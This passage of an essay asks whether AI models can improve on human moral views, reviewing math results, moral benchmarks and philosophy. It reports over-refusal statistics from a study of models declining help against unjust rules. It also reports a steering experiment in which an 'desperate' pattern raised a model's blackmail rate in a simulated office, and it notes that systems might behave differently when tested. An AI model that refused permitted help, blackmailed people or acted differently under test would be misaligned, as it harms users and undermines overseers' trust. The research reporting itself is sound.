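The most famous results came from OpenAI. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) claimed that an unreleased system had answered a question about fluids that had been open for about 90 years. The system's proof shows that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time. In October the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

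Outsiders can check some of the claims in these announcements more easily than others. OpenAI published a version of the Navier–Stokes proof that a computer can check. It did the same for many of the October results, but people have to check the rest. Outsiders will find it harder to confirm how the model found a proof and how often it failed. OpenAI published figures on how many problems it attempted in the October work, but they are its own figures. Adamczewski and Bloom share the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes and not failures. Epoch AI avoided this problem by fixing the list of conjectures before running its tests.

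The two kinds of evidence have since begun to overlap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of results, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

### What the proof checker does

All of Epoch AI's tests relied on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. The model has to write its whole proof in Lean, and a separate program then checks that the proof is of exactly the right statement, that it assumes nothing beyond a short list of permitted axioms, and that every step follows from earlier ones. The program rejects a proof that changes the definition of a term to make the conjecture easy.

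The checker lets people be confident in a proof without trusting the model or understanding what it did. This matters because AI proofs can be very hard to read. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) adds that mathematicians nevertheless believe the proof is correct.

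Even in mathematics, somebody has to make sure that the statement in Lean means what Erdős meant. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that a program had translated for the test. Lean also can't check whether a result is interesting.

One could write the Golden Rule argument against slavery in Lean, a proof checker, which would confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. It would do the same for Justice Holmes's argument for forced sterilisation if someone added the missing premises. The disputes over slavery and eugenics were mostly about premises, such as whether the Golden Rule applied to Africans. Moral philosophers lack the broad agreement about premises that mathematicians have about axioms.

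Ethics has partial substitutes for a proof checker. People can check a moral argument's factual claims against evidence and its steps against logic. They can compare its conclusion with their own judgments about particular cases, and ask the people a practice affects whether they accept it. But no combination of these checks settles a disagreement about premises the way Lean settles whether a proof is valid.

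The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence against the impossibility version of the objection, at least as a general claim about learning from human text. They are only weak evidence against the recognition version, because in mathematics a checker can verify the proof. If a model produced 166 unreadable pages defending a new moral view, people would have only the model's assurance that the view was right.

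### Coherence as a substitute for a checker

A model can check without outside help whether its judgments fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, a January 2026 study by Meysam Alizadeh and colleagues, tested how much this check can achieve. The study used Internal Coherence Maximization, a method that another group had developed. The method gives a set of unlabelled cases to a model that has only been pretrained, then searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score.

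The score has two parts. For the first, the method hides each case's label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled cases, and measures the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so the score is higher when the labels help to predict one another. The second part is a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling A better than B and B better than A. Because there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, the method starts with a few random labels, proposes changes one at a time, and keeps those that raise the score. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck.

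Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One test used 2,024 cases from the Commonsense Norm Bank, the collection of crowd workers' judgments used to train Delphi. For every model, the coherent labels agreed with the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared models trained on the coherent labels with models trained on human labels, and the coherent labels produced slightly better results for three of the four models.

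They then used ETHICS, a benchmark with separate sets of cases about justice, duties, everyday morality and which of two events is more pleasant. The coherent labels were less accurate than models trained on human labels, but models trained on the coherent labels caught up on most tasks. The gains were uneven, with one small model, Mistral, rising from 67 to 96 per cent on everyday morality but only from 49 to 60 per cent on comparisons of pleasantness.

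The model does surprisingly well without human labels, but "accurate" here means agreeing with the people who labelled the benchmark. If a model noticed a moral mistake that most crowd workers make, its answer would count as wrong, and a perfect score would mean it had repeated all their shared errors. ETHICS also discarded cases on which its labellers disagreed too much, including many where one might look for moral progress. The study shows that models can recover common moral opinion from pretraining, but it doesn't test whether they can improve on it.

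Coherence could make shared errors harder to remove. In a society that accepts slavery, the judgment that a man may sell his slave helps predict the judgment that he may whip the slave. A set of labels that accepted both could score better than one that condemned only the whipping. The search would find a consistent view, but probably the one most familiar from the training text.

A third test used a standard other than crowd opinion. It combined rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as immigrants or the deaf, and counted a model's denial that a group had a right as an error. Ordinary pretrained models made errors in about 12 per cent of cases and chatbots in about 10 per cent, while coherent labelling reduced the figure to about 4 per cent. This is closer to using a principle to correct a prejudice. However, many statements described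 the world as it is, so a model that denied that poor people have some right may have been reporting an injustice. All the models did much better when the statements said what rights people *should* have.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its record

If no program can check moral conclusions, people might instead check the reasoner. Bentham's Bulldog describes such a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several highly capable AI systems to reason in different ways. The systems might differ in how much they rely on intuitions about particular cases versus general principles, or in how much they favor simple theories over ones that fit every detail. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put moral questions to those that did best.

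The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's moral opinions, so nobody's moral blind spots can affect which systems pass. Bentham's Bulldog raises the objection that good reasoning about checkable questions may not be good reasoning about ethics. Science may mostly reward simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. The essay replies that very capable systems might lack some common human biases, such as the tendency to ignore how many people a problem affects, and that the proposal offers about as much assurance as anyone can get.

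Francis Galton is a difficult case for the proposal. A panel that chose moral advisers by their record on checkable questions might well have chosen him for his work in statistics. Some of his mistakes were factual, and a better reasoner with better evidence would have avoided them. But no forecasting record would have shown how much weight he ought to give a poor woman's wish to have children. One man is weak evidence against the proposal, which would compare methods across thousands of questions.

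One reader of the essay on Forethought's site suggested testing the systems on moral questions too, using ones whose answers people are already confident about. Another replied that people should also ask whether a system's rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves, regardless of its record.

Testing AI systems on settled moral questions would address the objection most directly, but today's systems were trained on text that contains the answers. Models trained only on older text would make a fairer test, if researchers could build capable ones. Researchers could look for a way of reasoning that would lead a model trained on the books available in 1750 to support the abolition of slavery, without leading one trained on the books available in 1900 to support forced sterilisation. They would have to choose the settled questions carefully, because if people today are confidently wrong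 about one, the test would favour systems that make the same mistake.

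## Present-day language models: recognising moral reasons and acting on them

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes AI systems' analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons, from their practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Either can exist without the other. John Woolman and his father both saw that slavery was wrong, but only the son did much about it, and some people who are poor at moral argument behave well anyway.

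Lazar and his colleagues have tested both abilities in recent models. He co-wrote all four studies discussed below, so they share some assumptions and are not independent checks on one another.

### Comparing models with philosophers

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, in 2025. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote criteria that a good analysis should meet, usually between 10 and 30. The team released 500 of the dilemmas with their criteria. Another language model scores a model's analysis by judging whether it meets each criterion. Even the strongest models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria.

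*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, which Lazar wrote with Menghang Zhu, argues that this result is too pessimistic because it came from comparing the models' essays with philosophers' lists of criteria, and an essay seldom covers everything its author could have thought of. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write their own criteria for a sample of 100 dilemmas, and used MoReBench's judging model to check how many of the philosophers' criteria the models' lists covered. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent, GPT-5.4 88 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 84 per cent.

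Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent, although their essays had scored below 60. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have most of the relevant moral knowledge. The measure may instead be too easy, because a long list of general considerations will include most of what a philosopher would want.

They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow by MoReBench's own rules. One required an answer about refusing medication to explain that this would leave the therapist without a clear plan. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini rewrote the narrow criteria in more general terms, the average score for the models' original essays rose from 71 to 89 per cent. Some of the rewriting seems fair, but vaguer requirements also make a test easier. All 13 models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, then scored within eight points of one another.

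These scores measure how many of the philosophers' points a model also makes, so a perfect score wouldn't show that it had gone beyond them. Zhu and Lazar's count of considerations that only one side raised is a closer test of that. It covers the 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. They included a consideration only if a numerical comparison of the wording and GPT-5.4, which read both lists, both assigned it to the same side. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 considerations that only a model had raised and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

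GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio of any model, 4.44 to 1, but it was also the judge in that count. It also wrote longer lists than the philosophers, averaging about 36 criteria per dilemma to their 23 in another sample of 100 dilemmas. A longer list will usually contain more items that the shorter one lacks.

Nearly half of the points that only the models raised concerned practical wisdom or the framing of the answer, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting definite steps. The philosophers raised slightly more unmatched points about consequences than the models did. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write a tribute to a favourite band after credible allegations against its singer. Only GPT-5.4 mentioned that being a lifelong fan might bias the journalist, and only the philosophers mentioned that the rest of the band might be blameless. Both are good points,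 but neither is a new moral view. Someone can also list a relevant consideration without acting on it, as a Quaker slaveholder in 1700 could have done with the Golden Rule while keeping his slaves.

### What the tests leave out

When Woolman's employer asked him for a bill of sale, nobody pointed out that this raised a moral question. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test models' moral abilities and found that almost all use scenarios in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one gave models a raw stream of information to search for those facts.

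Lazar describes a newer test that adds distractions, such as irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation, to 1,000 written scenarios. Models picked out much the same moral features with the distractions as without them. He acknowledges that the test may not be hard enough to reveal the models' weaknesses. A written scenario also leaves out most of what a person in the situation would see and hear.

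Like the ETHICS benchmark, most tests would penalise moral insight, since 52 of the 69 papers compare models' judgments with a reference standard such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Lazar and his colleagues try to avoid this by asking whether an answer is reasonable instead of whether it is correct. But Lazar defines a reasonable answer as one that is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. Benjamin Lay's views on slavery were well outside that range in Philadelphia in 1738, so the standard can't be used to identify reformers like him, though it makes sense for a product that people with very different beliefs will use.

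### Requests to get round bad rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied action by asking models to help people break rules. Its 1,290 requests concerned 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, families and religious groups. In some, the authority had no right to make the rule, or the rule was unfair or absurd. In others, someone was applying a sound rule unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One request came from a journalist facing censorship under an authoritarian government. Control requests concerned fair rules that a model ought not to help anyone evade.

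Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, and automated checks removed unsuitable ones, including cases in which a politically moderate person wouldn't immediately see the injustice. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers without knowing which model had written them. Two human reviewers agreed closely with its decisions about whether an answer gave the help requested.

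Models gave usable help with 24.6 per cent of the requests about bad rules and 4.2 per cent of those about fair ones. Pattison and colleagues count the remaining 75.4 per cent of answers about bad rules as refusals, but many of these offered sympathy, general information or a suggestion to use legal channels. A user might find such an answer useful even though it didn't provide what they asked for.

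Some refusals may have been sensible. Lazar writes in his essay that helping would have caused no harm in any of the cases, but the study's automated check found that 57.4 per cent of the bad-rule requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, for example about security systems. Models still refused 59.6 per cent of the other requests.

The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5 per cent of the bad-rule cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for fair rules. GPT-5.4 counted any answer that treated this as an open question, whatever it concluded, so the figure doesn't show how often the models agreed that the rule was bad. GPT-5.4 also found such discussion more often than the human reviewers did, so the true figure is probably lower. Even so, more than half of the refusals included some discussion of what might be wrong with the rule, and in those answers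 the models behaved rather like Woolman's father.

Results differed widely between developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8 to 11 per cent of the bad-rule requests, and letting the main model reason at length before answering made almost no difference. At the other extreme, xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent, but also with 33.5 per cent of requests to evade fair rules. Pattison and colleagues describe it as permissive and no better at telling good rules from bad. That is slightly harsh, because the gap between its two figures is a little above the average for all models, but helping with a third of the requests it should have refused is a serious fault. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models did best, though no model helped with most bad-rule requests while refusing nearly all of the fair-rule ones.

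Reformers also did more than help people break rules. Woolman, for example, broke no law when he refused to draw up a slaveholder's document. A closer test would be to ask models to help with something lawful and widely accepted but wrong, and see whether they objected. The studies of what models write about killing farmed animals come nearer to this than *Blind Refusal* does.

### Post-training and the case for caution

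Lazar blames post-training for the refusals. Developers train a model to obey their rules, and he thinks this also makes it insist that users obey everyone else's. In OpenAI's case he also blames the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The differences between developers fit this explanation but don't prove it, since companies also pretrain their models on different text. Google hasn't published its post-training methods, so outsiders can't say why Gemini did comparatively well.

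Developers have good reasons to make a chatbot more cautious than a person would be. Someone who helps a friend get round an unfair rule usually knows the friend and can ask around, whereas a chatbot has only a message from a stranger, who may have invented a story to get help they shouldn't have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message. Since all of them would get much the same answer, choosing that answer is more like setting a policy than making a single decision. According to the document, some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

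A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a fraction *p* of the senders would misuse the help and each do an amount of harm *h*, while each of the others would gain a benefit *b*. Helping everyone does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*.

If one sender in 1,000 would misuse the answer, refusing everyone is better only if the harm from each misuse is more than 999 times the benefit to each honest user. If one in ten would misuse it, the harm need only be more than nine times the benefit. This comparison easily justifies refusing to give instructions for making a biological weapon, but it would seldom justify refusing advice on having a guest to stay against a landlord's rules, even if many of the people asking were lying. The argument therefore gives little support to a habit of refusing harmless and dangerous requests alike.

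The risk that the model is mistaken is a stronger reason for caution. Harry Sharp, the Indiana doctor who sterilised inmates before any law allowed it, did great harm, but only in one institution. A widely used model that was equally mistaken about which rules to ignore could give the same bad advice to millions of people.

Refusing has downsides too, and Anthropic tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful answer is a safe one. Pattison and colleagues point out that people used to exchange advice about unjust rules on public forums, where others could find it later. If they ask chatbots in private instead, and the chatbots refuse, that archive will stop growing. Future models would then have less recent writing of this kind to learn from.

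### Whether a model's values fit together

The Quaker abolitionists showed slaveholders that their conduct conflicted with their principles. A model can reason this way from its own values only if those values are reasonably coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar 2026) tested models' coherence with groups of seven statements describing versions of the same situation, ordered from least to most desirable. A hypothetical group about religion might begin with a country that imprisons people for their faith and end with one that lets everyone worship freely. The study used 100 groups whose order GPT-5.5 had confirmed.

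They then had each model choose between each version and each of 30 other statements, making every choice 20 times. If a model chooses the fourth version over another statement half the time, it should choose the more desirable fifth version over that statement at least half the time. A group of versions passed against a given statement only if the model never chose a version less often than the one before it.

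On average, models passed 59.5 per cent of the time. Yet when models directly compared two versions from the same group, they ranked them in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time. They could tell which version was better, but their other choices often didn't reflect it.

Post-training seems to have made the values of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 much more coherent, although the test probably exaggerates the difference. With pretraining alone, GLM passed 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent after post-training. The best score was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 when it reasoned before answering. A model that gives the same answer to every version will pass, because its rate never falls, and Opus 4.6's rates changed little from one version to another. The pretrained GLM responded to the order more than Opus did, with a statistically significant trend in 87 per cent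 of comparisons against 58 per cent for Opus, but small dips along the way were enough to make it fail.

Models were least coherent about personal freedom and religion. Models that answered without extended reasoning passed about 40 per cent of the time on these subjects, compared with 68 per cent for statements about life and species. Extended reasoning raised the pass rate for life and species to 89 per cent but hardly changed the other two. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models are reproducing real disagreement in their training text. If so, models will be least coherent on the contested subjects where reformers are most likely to have something new to say.

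In his essay Lazar proposes a different explanation, which he has yet to test. Post-training may give a model a stable character only on the kinds of question it covers, so that on unfamiliar questions the model reverts to the mix of viewpoints it learned in pretraining. Developers could perhaps correct this by post-training models on a wider range of questions. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compared topics without measuring how familiar they were, though religion, at least, is a common topic in human writing.

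### Taboos and a developer's stated aims

Training a model to be harmless could also discourage it from questioning taboos. The people who rate its answers judge what is harmful or offensive by the standards of their own time. If Americans in 1930 had rated talkie's answers, many of them would have marked down a defence of interracial marriage, and the model would have learned not to give one. But taboos keep a lot of cruelty out of a model's answers, so developers can't simply remove this part of the training. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare two versions of a model that differ only in their harmlessness training.

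Anthropic has said it wants Claude's ethics to be able to develop. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company expects the constitution to change over time. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* (rickmossart) quotes Anthropic's statement that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". In the constitution, Anthropic explains that by good values it does not mean a fixed set of correct ones. It also acknowledges that its understanding of ethics is limited, and hopes that where Claude comes to see further than people do, it will help them see better.

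For now, however, Anthropic ranks human oversight of AI above Claude's other ethical judgments. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to stop or correct it, even when Claude is confident in its own judgment, because training may have given a model mistaken values without anyone noticing, and such a model could be just as confident as one with good values. Claude may still argue for an unpopular moral view, but it may not resist correction because of that view.

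The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic wants from Claude, not of how Claude behaves, and the company warns that the two may differ. Others may not want developers to aim for moral insight at all. Lazar would prefer very powerful AI to follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, rather than a more demanding moral ideal. Such a system might see that a common practice was wrong but not act on that view until the public came to share it.

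### Training text or later choices about conduct

Learning from human text is unlikely to be the main cause of the refusals in *Blind Refusal*. Most people would readily call the rules in these requests unjust, so a system that only repeated common opinion would have condemned the rules too. People also often advise one another on how to get round such rules. When Pattison and colleagues designed their categories, they drew on forums where people complain about employers and homeowners' associations. A model that continued this kind of writing would often have helped. Post-training is therefore the more likely cause, though confirming this would require testing the same requests on a model before and after post-training, which the study did not do.

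For this reason, the refusals don't support the circularity objection. None of these studies directly tested whether a model can reach a better moral view than its sources. Covering 89 per cent of philosophers' points shows that models have learned a lot about moral reasoning from human text, but not that they could reach a conclusion most people reject. The incoherence about religion and personal freedom may be a limit that does come from the text.

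Post-training also makes moral insight harder to test for. A model that has learned not to state unpopular conclusions may give the same answers as one that never reached them. Researchers who test only finished chatbots could therefore blame the training text for omissions that post-training caused.

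## What the reformers had that models may lack

According to the disanalogy reply, some people did improve on their cultures' moral opinion, but they did it with something models don't have. The table lists what each group of reformers and machines drew on. Readiness to make sacrifices, in the last column, isn't itself a source of insight, but it helps explain why some people acted on their insights and others didn't.

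| Case | Inference | New facts | Testimony | Felt experience | Social conflict | Readiness to bear costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quaker abolitionists | Main argument | Few | Reports of how slavers got captives | Lay in Barbados, Woolman's bill of sale | Disputes within the meetings | High for Lay and Woolman |
| Thomas Clarkson | Some | Many, first from books and later from ships | Traders, sailors and abolitionists | Distress at what he read | Little before 1787 | Gave up a church career |
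| Enslaved and formerly enslaved writers | Much of their published argument | Many | Their own and other captives' | Slavery itself | Resistance and escape | High |
| Early advocates for animals | Main argument | Anatomy and observation | None from the victims | Their own pain | Little | Gompertz lost his place in the Society |
| Eugenicists | Main argument | Claims about heredity, many of them wrong | Seldom sought from the people affected | None of the harm they proposed | Opposition in courts and legislatures | Low, since others paid |
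| Chess and mathematics models | Yes, along with pooling of human moves | Verdicts of a proof checker, in mathematics | None | None known | None | No known stake |
| Present-day language models | Capable but uneven | From text and users | In writing | None known | Objections from users and raters | No known stake |

All five groups of reformers used inference, and machines can do at least some of it. The eugenicists used it too, so inference alone can't explain why the others were right. Only the enslaved writers had lived through the wrong they described. The eugenicists differ most clearly from the rest in who bore the burdens of reform, but willingness to bear them is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong.

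The table may also make inference look more important than it was. People who publish an argument choose premises their readers accept, whatever first changed their own minds. Benjamin Lay may have turned against slavery when his wife found a man hanging in a Quaker household, and looked for arguments from scripture afterwards. If the conclusion also followed from what Quakers professed, his experience wasn't the only way to reach it. But somebody still has to notice that the conclusion is worth reaching, and a defender of the disanalogy reply can say that noticing this requires feeling.

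### Consciousness and the capacity to suffer

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent, and argues that it could not. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act for moral reasons, a being has to value things, which means that they matter to it.
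2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything. It also can't understand what it means to hurt someone, because that takes experience of pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing, as far as the evidence goes.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping. A person might offer because they know how aching arms feel. The robot doesn't know, so on her account it treats the stranger's trouble only as an instruction, and its "values" are items on a list with numbers attached.

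Even if all of this is right, it concerns whether a machine can be a responsible moral agent, not whether it can reach a better moral view. If a zombie had written Ottobah Cugoano's book, readers could still have followed its argument that buying a slave is receiving stolen goods. Véliz also writes that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. That was a fair description of most systems in 2021, but today's chatbots often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. She could reply that the argument works on a chatbot as an input and not as a reason, but that difference need not affect which conclusions the chatbot reaches.

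A better argument from suffering is that every person's moral starting points include some evidence about good and bad that did not come from anybody's opinion. A burn hurts whatever one's neighbours believe about burns. A model gets its information that pain is bad from the same body of text as the claim that slaves didn't much mind their condition. If everyone who wrote about a group was wrong about what its members felt, the members would know better from their own experience, but the model would not.

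This advantage is real but narrow, because it covers only a person's own pain. Humphry Primatt had to reason from his own pain to his horse's, and every reformer who wasn't a victim had to make the same kind of inference. Cugoano did have direct evidence that the usual excuses for slavery were false, and other people got that evidence from him, in person or in print.

Feeling pain might also teach people how much suffering matters. Somebody who has had both a toothache and a dull afternoon knows which is worse. A model would have to learn this from what people do to avoid each. Most readers of the slave narratives learned about suffering worse than their own in the same way. But Condorcet had felt pain and still thought that slaves could wait decades for their freedom.

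Some philosophers deny that moral competence requires feeling. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people count as full members of society if they have two capacities. One is a conception of the good, roughly a view of what is worth pursuing in life. The other is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair principles, apply them, and act because of them rather than merely in line with them.

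Understanding and applying a principle seem to require thought more than feeling. Acting *from* a principle is harder to establish in a machine, since it concerns motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Rawls distinguished this from mere compliance to rule out people who are fair only while it suits them. They therefore focus on whether someone would stay fair when it became inconvenient, and a machine could in principle have that disposition without feeling anything. Researchers could even test for it more thoroughly than they can in people, for instance by simulating a vote and checking whether a system behaves the same in the minority as in the majority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might notice the test and behave differently, and they don't think any current system has either capacity.

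Their argument is a good answer to Véliz on whether a being without feelings could be fair. It is less helpful on moral insight, because a sense of justice, understood this way, is a commitment to principles that somebody has already identified. A system very reliably committed to the accepted principles of Philadelphia in 1700 might have upheld either the Golden Rule or the customary exceptions to it.

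*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes that when a system forms rules, checks for consistency and generalises from principles, these count as genuine moral reasoning whenever they serve the same function as reasoning. It compares moral understanding with insight into a board game. Critics reply that processes with similar functions aren't necessarily the same kind of thing. The comparison helps in one respect, since nobody thinks a program's good move at Go is worse because the program didn't enjoy it. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and it may take feeling to know what counts as winning in ethics.

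### Building a machine that can feel

Bentham's Bulldog takes this last worry seriously, noting that a being unable to feel pleasure or pain might not see why pleasure is desirable and pain isn't. Bentham's Bulldog replies first that models pick up human intuitions from their training data, a point that also applies to intuition more generally. The second reply is that if moral reflection requires consciousness, developers should build conscious systems to do it.

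This second reply does limit the disanalogy. If models are disqualified because they lack consciousness, and not because they learned from human opinion, the circularity objection applies only to systems that aren't conscious. But the reply would be very hard to put into practice, partly because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests examining whether a system has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious. This helps in deciding how carefully to treat the system but doesn't show whether it feels anything.

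The same work explains why careful treatment would matter. Many people hold that any being with good or bad experiences deserves moral consideration. If they are right, developers who built a machine to understand suffering by experiencing it would risk wronging the machine in order to learn about existing wrongs.

The plan to give a machine consciousness might not achieve much either. The men who flogged horses in London were conscious and had all felt pain. A conscious machine would be in the same position as those men, and would still have to reach Primatt's view.

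### Sympathy, and whether moral judgment is a kind of feeling

Being moved by someone else's suffering is different from suffering oneself. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people tell right from wrong by feeling and not by reason alone, and that this feeling depends on sympathy, which passes one person's pleasure or distress on to another. The view that moral judgment rests on emotion is called sentimentalism.

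Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) is probably the best illustration of how sympathy could correct a culture. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has never questioned slavery and believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. Bennett observes that all of Huck's principles support slavery and only his sympathy leads him to protect Jim. If sympathy moved real people in the same way, they had a source of moral guidance that didn't depend on accepted principles, which is what the disanalogy reply needs.

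But Huck doesn't reach a new moral view. He concludes that he must be wicked and gives up on morality. To learn from his example that slavery was wrong, someone would also have to trust the feeling over the principle, and people can't tell from a feeling alone whether to trust it. Bennett's other examples include Heinrich Himmler, who spoke of the strain that mass murder put on his men and praised them for overcoming it. Himmler would have done better to follow his sympathy. But Galton's supporters also claimed to act from compassion, for future generations.

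Sympathy seems to have done more to keep the reformers working than to help them recognise what was wrong. Clarkson's distress followed his reading. Most of the people who pitied Lay in the snow had seen half-clothed slaves every winter without feeling the same pity. Hume knew that people sympathise more with those who are close or similar to them, and thought they correct for this by considering a person's character from a point of view that others could share. That correction is a form of reasoning that a model may be able to do.

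Lazar asks what a competent moral reasoner without feelings would mean for sentimentalism. Lazar leaves the question open, and the answer seems to depend on which sentimentalist claim one has in mind:

- Some sentimentalists hold that to judge an action wrong *is* to have a certain feeling about it. On this view a machine without feelings makes no moral judgments, however good its answers are. Its competence would not be a counterexample, but the view would also give no reason to expect its answers to be bad.
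- Others hold that an action is wrong if it would cause disapproval in an informed and impartial person. A machine could then be right about ethics much as a colour-blind person with a suitable instrument can be right about which apples are red.
- A third claim is about learning, and says that nobody can acquire sound moral judgment without feeling. A competent machine would count against this one, though only in part, because it would have learned from people who did have feelings. It would show that each new learner can do without them, and would leave open whether any moral knowledge could have arisen in a world where nobody felt anything.

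The first two claims don't support the circularity objection. The third supports the disanalogy reply, but only until someone shows that a model has good moral judgment about cases where its sources were wrong.

Lazar also raises the opposite possibility, that models' moral judgments might depend on something that works like emotion, which could be evidence for sentimentalism. Anthropic researchers have looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that they found 171 internal patterns corresponding to emotion concepts such as frustration and desperation, and that changing these patterns changed the model's behaviour. In one simulated office scenario, strengthening the "desperate" pattern while suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate at which the model resorted to blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. Doing the reverse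 reduced it to zero. The researchers call these states "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the patterns called fear in Claude deserve the name. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions, prepares the body to act and takes time to fade. They argue that Claude's patterns only influence what it writes, as any other feature of a conversation would. They also suspect that such a consistent pattern represents the idea of fear rather than fear itself, because brain studies find that the same human emotion looks different from one occasion to the next.

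Their point about attention matters for moral insight because sympathy would mainly have given a reformer a reason to keep looking at something others passed by. They may go too far in denying that models have anything like this, since a language model weights parts of a text differently depending on what surrounds them. Researchers could test whether strengthening an emotion pattern makes a model identify more of the people harmed in a story. The blackmail result shows that emotion-like states need not improve conduct.

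### Seeing a particular person

Iris Murdoch thought that much of moral life happens before anyone makes a decision, in how people see each other. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him and finds his wife vulgar and tiresome. The mother behaves perfectly throughout. But she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and gradually comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. No new fact or principle changes her mind. Murdoch calls what the mother does "attention", meaning a patient and just regard for an individual.

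If moral insight depends on attention of this kind, it may be hard to get from text, because a description already reflects how its writer sees the subject. The mother could have written an accurate letter about her daughter-in-law in either frame of mind, and a reader would have absorbed her opinion along with the facts.

The reformers' closest parallel is John Woolman's bill of sale, which made a belief he probably already had harder to ignore. Clarkson reached his view without any such encounter. Inattention may have mattered more in the white abolitionists' later mistakes. People who thought freed slaves were lazy had usually not looked closely at what a particular family was growing on its own land.

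Tests of language models have mostly avoided this problem. Lazar notes that anyone who reduces a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done nearly all the work of noticing what matters. In his group's first study, in 2025, models and people analysed twelve short written cases, and judges who didn't know whether a model or a person had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly. But when the researchers added irrelevant material, the models' ratings tended to fall compared with the human ones. Twelve cases are too few to be conclusive, and his later, larger test found that distractions made little difference.

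Lazar's group has since moved from text to video filmed from a person's point of view, labelling what was morally significant in 190 clips. Video contains much more irrelevant detail than text, so it is a better test of noticing what matters. Lazar makes no definite claim about how well models do on it, and the study has no human results for comparison.

A model also encounters particular people in conversation. Someone who describes her landlord or her mother to a chatbot gives it details that no book contains. She can also correct its misunderstandings and answer follow-up questions, whereas nobody could question Equiano about his *Narrative* after he died. Such a conversation conveys less than knowing someone for years, and usually only one side, but it is still more than Clarkson had in the summer of 1785.

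### Intuitions, and the errors that come with them

Some moral beliefs don't seem to rest on any argument. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), held that mature people who have thought carefully can simply see that there is a reason to keep a promise or to avoid hurting someone. He treated the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of a science. If Ross is right, a moral argument can be no better than the intuitions it starts from, and a being unable to have those intuitions would have no premises to reason from.

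All the reformers relied on intuition in this sense. The Quakers' Golden Rule argument begins from a rule they derived only from scripture, and Bentham offered no proof that suffering is bad. But slaveholders shared these intuitions. The reformers differed from them in where they applied the intuitions.

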